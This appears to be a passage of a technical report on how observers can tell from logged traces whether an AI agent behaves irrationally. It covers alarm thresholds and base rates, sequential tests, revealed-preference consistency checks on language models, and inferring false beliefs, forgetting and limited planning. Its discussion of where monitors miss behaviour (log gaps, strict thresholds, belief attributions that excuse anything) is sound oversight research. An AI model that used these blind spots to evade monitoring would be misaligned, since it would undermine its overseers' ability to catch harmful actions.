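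In general,

odds that an alarm is right = odds that a trace is irrational × detection rate / false alarm rate.

If 1% of traces are irrational, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of rational traces, the odds that a flagged trace is irrational are 1/99 × 95/5, or about 0.19, which is a probability of 16%. If 10% of traces were irrational, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

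Published precision figures can therefore mislead an observer whose agents rarely misbehave. Wang and colleagues' detector had a precision of 77% on taxi detours in a test set where one trace in seven was a detour. Their figures imply that it flagged about 4% of normal journeys. If 1% of journeys were detours, its precision would be about 17%. At the same rate, its precision on ship detours would fall from 29% to about 4%.

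A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more irrational traces. Suppose raising the threshold in the example cuts the detection rate to 80% and the false alarm rate to 1%, and each alarm takes ten minutes to review.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Irrational traces caught | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Alarms that are right | 16% | 45% |
| Review time | 98 hours | 30 hours |

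The looser threshold takes about 68 more hours and catches 15 more irrational traces. It is worth using if catching an irrational trace saves more than about 4.6 hours of work. That is probably true for an agent that can delete a customer's data, even though five alarms in six are false, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photos.

Observers can also use two thresholds and leave the cases in between undecided. Caulfield Curley and colleagues did this when classifying goalkeepers during play. They averaged the latest 35 predictions, on a scale from 0 (adversarial) to 1 (normal). An average below 0.05 counted as adversarial, above 0.8 as normal, and anything else as undecided. The classifier left 9.6% of adversarial goalkeepers and 1.9% of normal ones undecided, and classified all the others correctly. An observer could send the undecided cases to a slower, more careful check.

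A threshold set too high can also make a good detector slow to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander, measuring how often each gave a faulty moment a higher score than a normal moment at the same point in the flight. The best detector averaged 87%, but it took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data. The second-best averaged 84% and took an average of 49 steps.

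When the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of faulty moments, each of these two detectors also flagged about 38% of normal moments. The 5% in the example above would therefore be a good result on a varied set of faults.

### Checking the same trace repeatedly

An observer who monitors an agent live may check its trace after every action. If 20 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Checks on a growing trace reuse earlier actions, so they aren't independent and the chance is usually lower, but it can still be high. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard 5% test repeated at every new observation gave a false alarm on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

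Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test has this problem too, since it calculates a new p-value at every step without correcting for the earlier ones. Their accuracy measure, the share of steps with the right verdict, partly hides the problem because one false rejection in 10,000 steps barely lowers that share. An observer who acted on the first rejection, however, would already have stopped the agent.

One solution is to set the threshold using whole traces. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) records the highest score that each successful trace in a set reaches at any step, then sets the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it. An observer can do the same with normal traces, but needs at least 59 to be 95% confident that at most 5% of normal traces will ever raise an alarm. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest score in the set. Lowering the 5% limit to 1% requires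 at least 299 traces.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested this by predicting which attempts by language model agents would end in a wrong answer. On one set of questions, they set a limit of false alarms on 40% of successful attempts. The unadjusted scores flagged 84% of failures and 60% of successes, while their method flagged 78% of failures and 31% of successes.

Another solution is a test designed for continuous checking. The observer starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the expected policy at each step, at odds that are fair if the agent follows that policy. If the agent does follow it, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the observer watches.

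Suppose the delivery robot normally takes the lift on 90% of trips and the ramp on 10%, and the observer suspects that it now takes each on half of its trips. Each ramp trip multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each lift trip multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. For a normal robot, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 1, so the bet is fair. Two ramp trips in a row at the start take the stake to 25 and raise the alarm. If there is a lift trip between them, the stake reaches only about 14, which is too low to raise the alarm, so the observer keeps watching.

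*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses bets of this kind to check whether agents are following a target policy. The method serves much the same purpose as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test, but the observer can check at every step without inflating the false alarm rate.

### Missing steps

Gaps in the log make detection less likely. Suppose each irrational trace contains one bad action and the log records only 60% of actions. The detector in the earlier example would then catch at most 57 of the 100 irrational traces. If it still gave 495 false alarms, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct.

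Gaps can also cause false alarms, depending on which steps are missing. If the robot's log loses trips at random, the betting test is still valid but takes longer to detect a change. But if the log loses 80% of lift trips and no ramp trips, ramps make up 36% of the recorded trips instead of 10%. The stake will then almost certainly reach 20 eventually, even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

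In a similar case, Mittag and colleagues simulated some faults by altering the record of a normal flight afterwards, so the lander itself had behaved normally. When they replaced random readings with zeros, the best detector raised an alarm within one step on average. When they delayed the readings instead, the detector that best separated delayed from normal records usually raised no alarm until near the end of the flight, if at all. An observer who took every alarm as a sign of a fault in the agent would blame the lander for the zeroed readings and overlook most of the delays.

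The observer should set the threshold using normal traces with the same kinds of gaps as the traces they will monitor. If they have only complete traces, they can delete the entries that the live log usually omits, then retrain the model and recalculate the threshold. This won't recover the missing evidence, but it stops ordinary gaps from looking like unusual behaviour.

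## Testing choices for consistency when some are missing

Economists have a precise test for contradictory choices. An agent passes if some stable preference could have produced all its choices. The test doesn't require a list of candidate goals or a model of normal behaviour.

### Revealed preference

An agent that buys one thing when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes what it bought at least as much. Suppose a coding agent has 5 credits a day to spend on automated testing and code review, both charged by the hour. The numbers below come from *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (Varian, 1988).

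| Day | Price of testing | Price of review | Testing bought | Review bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 5 | 4 |

On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's combination for 4 credits and spent the fifth credit on more testing or review. It didn't, so it must prefer Monday's combination. But on Tuesday it passed up Monday's combination in the same way, which implies the opposite preference. If the agent always has some use for more testing or review, no stable preference fits both choices.

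The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to chains of choices. If an agent's choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that it likes combination A at least as much as B, GARP requires that it never choose B when A would have cost less.

By Afriat's theorem, choices satisfy GARP if and only if there is a utility function, a rule that gives every combination a number, under which each choice was the best the agent could afford (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). If an agent's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of them against the same standard can show that they are irrational.

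The theorem also provides a way to check. For each choice *t*, the observer looks for a utility *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ, which is roughly the value of one more credit at that time. For every pair of choices *s* and *t*, these must satisfy

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of *s* at *t*'s prices − cost of *t* at *t*'s prices).

For the coding agent, the cost difference is 4 − 5 = −1 on both days. Tuesday's utility must therefore be lower than Monday's by at least Monday's λ, and Monday's utility must be lower than Tuesday's by at least Tuesday's λ. These conditions can't both hold, because both values of λ are positive.

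### How serious a contradiction is

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so one trivial mistake counts as much as constant waste. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) measured how severe the violations were for 38 consumers and found their behaviour very close to optimal.

The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index. The observer multiplies each budget by a factor *e* when working out what else the agent could have afforded. The index is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. The coding agent's contradiction disappears once 5*e* falls below 4, so its index is 0.8. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) gives the usual monetary interpretation, that an agent with this score wastes up to 20% of each budget, here one credit in five, through inconsistent choices.

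The index can understate how inconsistent an agent is, because it depends on the smallest budget cut that would break each contradiction. If Tuesday's combination had cost 4.95 credits on Monday, shrinking the budgets by just over 1% would have removed the contradiction, and the index would be 0.99. On Tuesday, the agent would still have passed up a combination that it preferred and that would have left it a spare credit. If the cost on Monday had been exactly 5, the index would be 1 even though the choices violate GARP. Andrews notes that "money pump" indices, which measure how much a trader could extract from the agent, avoid this last problem. However, they can jump after a tiny change in the agent's choices.

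### How often random choices would pass

Passing the test means little if almost any agent would pass. Suppose an agent divides its 5 credits at random each day, with every split equally likely. At the prices in the table, it contradicts itself only if, on both days, it spends less than a third of its budget on that day's cheaper service. The chance of that is 1/9, so a random agent has an 8/9 chance of passing.

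More choices make the test stronger. With five choices at each day's prices, a random agent passes about 25% of the time, and with ten, about 3%. But extra choices don't help if relative prices never change, because an agent that always spends its whole budget can't violate GARP when only the size of the budget varies.

The same applies to choices between pairs of options. An agent choosing at random between each pair of three software libraries produces a consistent ranking three times in four. With seven libraries there are 21 pairs, and random choices produce a consistent ranking about once in 416 attempts.

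### When part of each choice is hidden

Losing whole choices from the record can't create a contradiction. If a stable preference fits all the choices, it also fits any subset of them. Afriat's index, like the rationality measure, can therefore only stay the same or rise when choices are missing.

Losing part of each choice is much worse than losing some choices entirely. Varian showed that if the observer can't fully see one of the goods the agent bought, there may be almost nothing left to test.

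| What the observer knows about the hidden good | What the visible choices must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Amounts but not prices | GARP within each group of choices that have the same amount of the hidden good; nothing if every amount differs |
| Prices but not amounts | Nothing |
| Neither | Nothing |
| Amounts, and an upper limit on spending | Some restrictions, depending on the limit |

Suppose the coding agent also bought 1 unit of storage on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, at prices missing from the log. If storage cost 1.5 credits a unit on Monday, the agent spent 6.5 credits that day, and Tuesday's full purchase would have cost 7 at Monday's prices. The agent couldn't afford that, so its choice on Monday no longer shows that it preferred Monday's purchase to Tuesday's, and the contradiction disappears.

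Any Monday price above 1 credit has this effect. The contradiction remains if the observer knows that the agent spent less than 1 credit on storage that day. It also remains if the agent bought the same amount of storage on both days, since storage then adds equally to the two totals.

*A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (van Bruggen, 2016) gives a counterexample with three choices to Varian's proof for known prices and hidden amounts, but also gives a new proof that the result is correct. The new proof uses hidden amounts that rise so fast that the agent could never have afforded a later purchase at the time of an earlier one, so the choices can't contradict each other.

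An observer usually can't see all the goods an AI agent chooses. A log may show what the agent paid for testing and review but not how much computation it used to check the code on its own. Varian concludes that the usual tests actually test whether preferences over the visible goods are independent of everything else the agent cares about. An agent that fails them may be inconsistent, or its preferences may depend on something the observer can't see.

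*Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing prices instead of purchases. Monday's purchase would have been cheaper at Tuesday's prices, so the agent should prefer Tuesday's prices. But Tuesday's purchase would have been cheaper at Monday's prices, so the agent should also prefer Monday's, which is a contradiction even if it bought other things. The test must assume that the agent has a stable way of weighing the benefit of the visible goods against what it spends on them. That assumption rules out explanations like the unseen storage.

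### When a theory fits only the choices on record

No log contains every choice an agent could face. De Clippel and Rozen (2021) point out in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* that even ten options allow 1,013 different choice problems. The missing choices don't affect a test for a stable ranking, because a ranking that fits the observed choices also determines the rest. Looser theories, which allow for limited attention or simple shortcuts, can seem to fit every observed choice even when no choices in the unobserved problems would be consistent with the theory.

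Take the coding agent that picks library A over B, B over C, and C over A. An observer might propose the theory that it always picks an option that no other available option beats. This fits each of the three choices if the chosen library beats the other. But then every library is beaten by another, so the agent could pick nothing if it had to choose from all three. The observed choices therefore have no extension consistent with the theory, so the theory doesn't explain them.

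The problem is harder to spot in a theory of limited attention, where the agent picks the best option it notices and removing an option it hadn't noticed changes nothing. De Clippel and Rozen give six choices, shown here with the options relabelled.

| Options | Choice |
|---|---|
| A, D | D |
| D, E | E |
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, D | A |
| B, C, D | B |
| B, D, E | D |

When offered A, C and D, the agent chooses A, but it chooses D once C is removed. So it had noticed C and must prefer A to C. When offered B, D and E, it chooses D, but it chooses E once B is removed, so it must prefer D to B.

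The observer never saw the agent choose between B and C alone, but the agent's other choices imply contradictory answers. It chose C from A, B and C although it prefers A, so it hadn't noticed A and would still choose C from B and C alone. It also chose B from B, C and D although it prefers D, so it hadn't noticed D and would still choose B from B and C alone.

Earlier methods would have accepted these six choices as consistent with limited attention. De Clippel and Rozen also prove that testing this theory is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Testing becomes easy if the record includes certain overlapping choice problems. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) shows that, with complete data, most such theories fit a share of all possible choice patterns that shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows. The theories are therefore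 demanding in principle, but an incomplete record can make them seem to fit any behaviour.

### Tests on language models

Language models are convenient to test because an observer can ask them thousands of questions. According to Andrews, a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks involving risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than that of human subjects. VoxEU's *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2025) adds that the scores depended on how the researchers framed the tasks.

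*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four later models. Each model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, 25 times in a row. In the risk task, chance decided which account paid out. In the social task, one account belonged to another player. The table gives the average efficiency index over 100 runs.

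| Task and model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Risk: DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Risk: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Risk: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Social: GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Social: DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Social: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
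| Social: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

Human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.86 to 0.98. Changing the format had almost no effect on the two large models but a large effect on the two small ones. In the standard format, simulated agents that chose at random scored significantly lower than all four models, so the test had enough power to distinguish the models from them.

However, the test can't detect some very simple rules. A model that put 50 points in each account every time, whatever the exchange rates, would score a perfect 1, because an agent maximising the product of the two payoffs would make the same choices. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model took the exchange rates into account.

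Telling the models to act as people of different ages, backgrounds or occupations did not affect their consistency. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports the opposite, with an index of only 0.30 for a model acting as an economist. But it also gives GPT's score in the 2023 study as 0.873, which conflicts with the figure Andrews reports, so its result is doubtful.

Later studies found more inconsistency by changing details that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk. Every model preferred an investment that was better on both counts, and scores for transitivity (preferring A to C after preferring A to B and B to C) ranged from 0.857 to 1. But when the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one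 position in the list. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

Buchanan and Foster calculated the transitivity scores after averaging over both orders of the options, and averaging can make inconsistent choices look consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama. Each model judged which of two acts was morally worse, for every pairing of seven kinds of wrong. The models did this at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in all.

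A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. Random choices would fit one in only 1 of every 416 sets, so the models had some preference structure. But in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking or the pattern of contradictions. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same moral ranking. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

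Random variation between repeated runs doesn't account for such results. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain models' inconsistent choices, and rejected that explanation for every combination of model and dataset.

A model's answers can also depend on the form of the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked what the user would pay for flights, flats and hotels. Suppose two flights each cost $300, and a model says the user would pay up to $400 for the first and $340 for the second. If asked how much the second flight's price must change to make the two equally attractive, the model should say it must fall by $60. Ford and colleagues found large, persistent disagreements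 between answers to the two kinds of question. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, these results cast doubt on their advice more than on their own goals.

Models choose more consistently when they reason before answering. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if a more desirable version never won less often than a less desirable one. This standard is strict, since one changed answer in 20 can cause a failure. Reasoning raised the pass rate from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4, from 54.1% to 74.3% for the smaller Mini model, and from 25.3% to 58.2% for Nano, the smallest. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, likewise found that models that reason first satisfy the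 axioms of rational choice more often. Wasson and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster tested models without reasoning, so their results probably understate the consistency of agents that reason before they act.

Andrews suggests posing the same problem in several wordings and counting any conflict between the answers as a violation. This rule is sensible when the observer can question the agent. An observer with only a log may not know how each choice was worded, and so could mistake an effect of wording for a change of preference.

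### Wrong goals and reasonable reversals

An agent can pass every consistency test while pursuing a terrible goal. For example, a coding agent that always picks the fastest way to free disk space, regardless of what it deletes, chooses consistently. Andrews acknowledges that consistency is not enough for good behaviour, and Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting an agent requires its values to be reasonable as well as coherent. Passing also doesn't show which goal the agent has, since many utility functions can fit the same choices.

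Conversely, a reversal can be reasonable if circumstances have changed. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) mentions a shopper who buys paper towels one day and soap another, which makes sense given what the shopper already has at home. The coding agent may have wanted more review on Monday because it was changing security code, and more testing on Tuesday because it was changing a calculation.

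Varian's result for known amounts and hidden prices also applies here, because the good with the hidden price can be a circumstance, such as the type of code. Choices then have to be consistent only with others made in the same circumstances. The observer should decide in advance which circumstances count, because counting enough of them would remove almost any contradiction. Those that count should be good reasons to choose differently, such as the type of code but not the order in which the options appear.

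Sorting choices by circumstance makes the test weaker. With ten choices at each of two days' prices, a random agent passes about 3% of the time. If those twenty choices come from ten types of code, with one choice per type at each day's prices, the observer can compare only the two choices within each type, and a random agent passes about 31% of the time.

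## Checking whether false beliefs or limited resources explain the behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot drives up to a locked door without fetching the key first. The trip was foolish if the robot knew the door was locked, but if it thought the door was open, it was taking the shortest route. The observer can't tell which from the trip alone, because the robot moves the same way in both cases.

Persiani and Hellström describe a similar case in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents*. A computer that manages a building detects a person walking towards a locked door without the key. Since the computer has more information about the building than the person does, it should infer that the person wrongly believes the door is open.

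### How the verdict depends on the false belief

Suppose the robot's trip takes 10 minutes if it fetches the key first. Driving straight there takes 4 minutes if the door is open and 16 if it is locked, because the robot then has to go back for the key. If the robot believes the door is locked with probability *p*, it expects the direct route to take 4 + 12*p* minutes. That is less than 10 if *p* is below 0.5, so driving straight there was sensible if the robot thought the door was probably open.

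Suppose a robot drives straight to a locked door 95% of the time when it thinks the door is open, and 5% of the time, through carelessness, when it knows the door is locked. If an observer sees the robot drive straight there, their judgement of whether it had a false belief or was careless depends on how likely the false belief was before the trip.

| Probability of a false belief before the trip | Probability after seeing the trip |
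|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

Two observers with different priors can see the same trip and reach opposite conclusions. The prior should come from facts about the building and the robot, such as how often someone locks the door and how often the robot's map is out of date.

A false belief excuses the robot only if it had good reason to hold that belief. The subjective standard judges a decision by the agent's evidence, so a robot that had just read a "locked" sign has no excuse. Its route made sense given its belief, but the sign contradicted that belief.

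Okcu and colleagues point out that an agent can act badly because it has false beliefs about its situation, because it prefers a bad outcome, or because it fails to turn adequate beliefs and preferences into the right action. These failures can look alike but need different fixes. For example, a better map would help a robot that wrongly believed a door was open, but not one that knew the door was locked and left getting the key out of its plan.

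### Inferring beliefs and goals together

The robot may not want to go through the door. Suppose there is a charger beside the door, and the observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot is heading for the room and a 20% chance that it is heading for the charger. The observer also thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot wrongly believes the door is open. A robot that wants the charger drives straight there 95% of the time, whatever it believes about the door.

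The robot then tries the door handle. Suppose the probability of this is 95% for a robot that wants to enter the room and thinks the door is unlocked, 10% for one that wants to enter but knows the door is locked, and 2% for one that came for the charger.

| Goal and belief | Before the trip | After the robot drives to the door | After it tries the handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, thinks the door is open | 8% | 25% | 91% |
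| Room, knows it is locked | 72% | 12% | 5% |
| Charger, thinks the door is open | 2% | 6% | under 1% |
| Charger, knows it is locked | 18% | 57% | 4% |

After the drive, the charger is the best explanation. After the robot tries the handle, a false belief is by far the most likely explanation. An observer who assumed the robot's beliefs were always true could choose only between the second and fourth rows, and would put the probability of carelessness at 51% instead of 5%.

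*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presented a model that jointly infers an agent's beliefs, desires and what it has perceived. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to a game in which a player looks for keys hidden in boxes to unlock doors and reach one of four gems.

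The model represents a belief as a set of possible states of the maze, each with a weight. When the player opens a box and finds it empty, the model discards every state with a key in that box. It assumes that the player usually picks actions with a low remaining cost, averaged over the states the player still considers possible. This average is quick to compute, but it assigns no value to actions that only gather information.

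The model then compares every combination of goal, initial belief and true state. To keep the number manageable, it builds each belief by dividing three equal units of weight among the possible states. That gives 10 beliefs for three states and 220 for ten. With four goals, there are 120 combinations for three states and 8,800 for ten.

In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3. This suggests that the player believes box 3 is empty, since a player who expected a key there would probably have looked. The player then finds box 2 empty and walks back towards box 3, so they may have thought all along that box 3 was merely less promising than box 2. An observer whose log stopped before the player turned back would have attributed too strong a belief to them.

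About 200 people watched such scenes and rated statements about what the player believed. The model's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were. This is good evidence that people allow for false beliefs when they interpret behaviour, but the study measured agreement with human observers, so it doesn't show how often the people or the model were right.

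Someone still has to decide which beliefs to consider and what the agent could see. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of this by proposing a model of the agent and repeatedly adjusting it.

### An agent that forgets

An agent can also hold a false belief because it has forgotten something it once knew. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model an agent that forgets each stored sighting of an important object with probability θ at every step. The agent forms its belief from the sightings it still remembers and acts well given that belief.

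Zhu and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in a corridor and can see only the squares around it. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the agent has to go to the arm at the top that holds the same object. Its behaviour depends on its memory:

- With θ = 0, it looks at the object once and goes straight to the correct arm.
- With θ = 0.4, it looks several times before leaving.
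- With θ = 0.7, it often forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- With θ = 1, it never visits the room and picks an arm at random.

The last agent looks the most careless, but for an agent that forgets at once, visiting the room would be a waste of time.

The observer knows neither θ nor what the agent currently remembers. Zhu and colleagues estimate both with a nested particle filter. The filter keeps a set of weighted guesses about θ and, for each of these, a set of weighted guesses about the contents of the agent's memory. After each new action, it does the following:

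1. It adds the agent's latest observation to each guessed memory and simulates one step of forgetting.
2. It works out what an agent with that memory would believe.
3. It calculates the probability that an agent with that belief would have taken the observed action.
4. It multiplies the weight of the guessed memory by that probability.
5. It multiplies the weight of each θ by the total of its guessed memories' new weights, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

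Suppose the observer considers only θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.7 and thinks them equally likely. The agent saw a ball, has since had two chances to forget it, and now turns back towards the room. Assume the probability of turning back is 5% if the agent remembers the ball and 90% if it has forgotten. An agent with θ = 0.1 has a 19% chance of having forgotten, so its probability of turning back is 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 0.9, or about 0.21. For θ = 0.7, the probability of turning back is about 0.82. Seeing the agent turn back therefore raises the probability that θ is 0.7 from 50% to about 80%.

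The probability that the agent has forgotten the ball rises to 96%, so the observer can be fairly sure why the agent turned back but still unsure how bad its memory is.

Zhu and colleagues ran the filter on simulated agents with eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1, for 100 steps each. The average error in the estimate of θ had fallen 90% by step 45 and 95% by step 78, and it ended at 0.009. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the filter took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two limits lead to similar actions.

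Recovery was slower at the highest setting of a parameter τ. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a higher τ making the agent act more randomly, but under the formula in their main text a higher τ would make it act less randomly, so either the explanation or the formula must contain a mistake.

This quick recovery depends on the observer already knowing the agent's goal, the layout and rules of the maze, everything the agent saw and did, and the general form of its forgetting. The filter also needs a policy worked out beforehand for each value of θ. The test agents forgot in exactly the way the filter's memory model describes. If an agent forgot in some other way, the filter would still return a value of θ, but that value might mean very little. Zhu and colleagues accept that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

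Missing log entries also cause problems, because the filter can't simulate what the agent forgot without a record of what the agent saw. A coding agent can similarly lose information when a session outgrows the agent's context window, the amount of text it can work from at once. The observer may not need to infer this loss, since a good log records when the software dropped or summarised earlier text.

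### Searching for beliefs that make the behaviour rational

Persiani and Hellström assume much less about the agent. They take it to be rational and search for beliefs and goals that make its actions look efficient. Each combination gets the score

*R* = exp(*n*₁ − *n*₂),

where *n*₁ is the number of steps in the shortest plan for the goal and *n*₂ the number in the shortest plan that includes the observed actions. Both plans have to make sense given the beliefs in that combination.

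In the door example, with one minute as one step, the score is exp(10 − 16), or about 0.002, if the robot wants the room and knows that the door is locked. The score is 1 if the robot wants the room but thinks the door is open, and also if it wants the charger. The search therefore finds several explanations with a perfect score and needs priors to choose between them.

There are usually too many combinations of goals and beliefs to try them all, so the algorithm draws some at random, scores them with a planning program and stores the results. It then redraws from this store, favouring high scores, and shifts its probabilities for each goal and each possible belief towards the combinations it drew. It repeats this until the probabilities settle.

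Persiani and Hellström tested the algorithm on nine standard planning environments, with four candidate goals for each problem. It identified the right goal 93% of the time when it saw 30% of the actions, and 94% when it saw 50% or 70%. They write that it also found the correct beliefs with high accuracy, but their accuracy figure covers only goals. Their evidence on beliefs is indirect and measures how far the states in the inferred plans differed from the true ones. Even with 70% of the actions visible, the average difference was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means identical.

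The algorithm also had a head start in the test, because its initial list of possible beliefs contained all the agent's true beliefs plus some random extra ones. On long traces it had trouble converging unless the researchers filled the store beforehand and reused results from shorter traces.

### How a flexible search can excuse anything

If the observer may attribute any belief to the agent, no behaviour is irrational. For example, a robot that drives ten laps of the lobby may believe that doing so will unlock the door. Adding beliefs to the rationality measure, like adding goals, can only raise the best score.

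*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. But an observer of an AI agent frequently sees only its actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an observer can only partly infer an agent's model of the world from its behaviour, even when that behaviour is competent.

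Priors can keep the search in check if they give false beliefs a low probability. Suppose an agent's behaviour would make perfect sense if it held three separate false beliefs, and that an agent with none of them would behave this way 5% of the time through carelessness. If each false belief has a prior probability of 5%, carelessness is about 340 times as likely as the three false beliefs. If each has a prior of 50%, the three false beliefs are 20 times as likely as carelessness. Persiani and Hellström used 50% for every possible belief. That is reasonable for finding a goal when the observer knows nothing about the agent's beliefs, but it makes false beliefs far too easy to accept as an explanation when judging whether the agent behaved irrationally.

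The observer should also test a proposed belief, like a newly proposed goal, on actions other than the one it was meant to explain. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a behavioural definition from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent believes something only if it acts as though it were true and would act differently on observing that it was false. A robot on its way to the charger would take the same route whether or not it thought the door was locked, so its trip provides no evidence about that belief. This is why the odds between the two charger rows in the table above stay at 1 to 9 throughout.

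### Limited planning

An agent with true beliefs and a good memory may still choose badly because it can't plan far enough ahead. Many models treat such mistakes as random noise, so that the probability of an error depends only on how much worse the chosen action is. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a hypothetical agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one and fetches it when the path is easy to find. In another maze, the path to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and the agent settles for the blue one. The values of the actions are the same in both mazes, so a noise model can't explain the difference.

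Jacob and colleagues infer how long the agent planned. They run a planning program on the same problem and record which action it would choose if it stopped after one step, two steps and so on. They then look for the stopping point that best matches the agent's choice. According to MIT News' *To build a better AI helper*, the idea came from studies of chess players, which showed that players think for less time about simple moves and that stronger players plan for longer in difficult games.

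Suppose the program chooses the wrong route for the delivery robot when it looks up to four moves ahead, and the right one when it looks five or more ahead. The robot takes the wrong route, so it probably looked no more than four moves ahead. On another problem, the program has to look at least three moves ahead to find the right route, and the robot finds it, so its limit seems to be three or four. If the robot then fails on a problem that requires looking only two moves ahead, limited planning is a poor explanation, unless the limit varies a lot. Jacob and colleagues allow for some variation by estimating a probability for each limit.

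Tests of the method used mazes with five possible exits, a game in which one person describes a colour for another to pick out, and human chess. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the agent's next action or, in the colour game, the colour the speaker meant.

| Test | Inferred planning limit | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | 44% | 20% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
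| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The method produced a large gain only in the mazes, where the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumes. It recovered their planning limits almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit. So an observer may learn how far an agent plans ahead without learning its goals.

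The method's main advantage with human players is that its estimates make sense. In chess, the inferred limits were higher for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games. The alternative model showed a similar but weaker pattern.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) separates mistaken plans from mistakes unrelated to planning, such as accidental actions and temporarily confused goals. Someone who turns back for their keys after one step out of the house probably made a slip, while someone who first walks all the way to the bus stop probably forgot to plan for the keys.

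An observer who allows only for slips can misread an agent that is confused about its goal. In one trace, an agent that wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks first spells "paer". A noise model gave "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer", a higher probability than "pear", while people correctly stuck with "pear".

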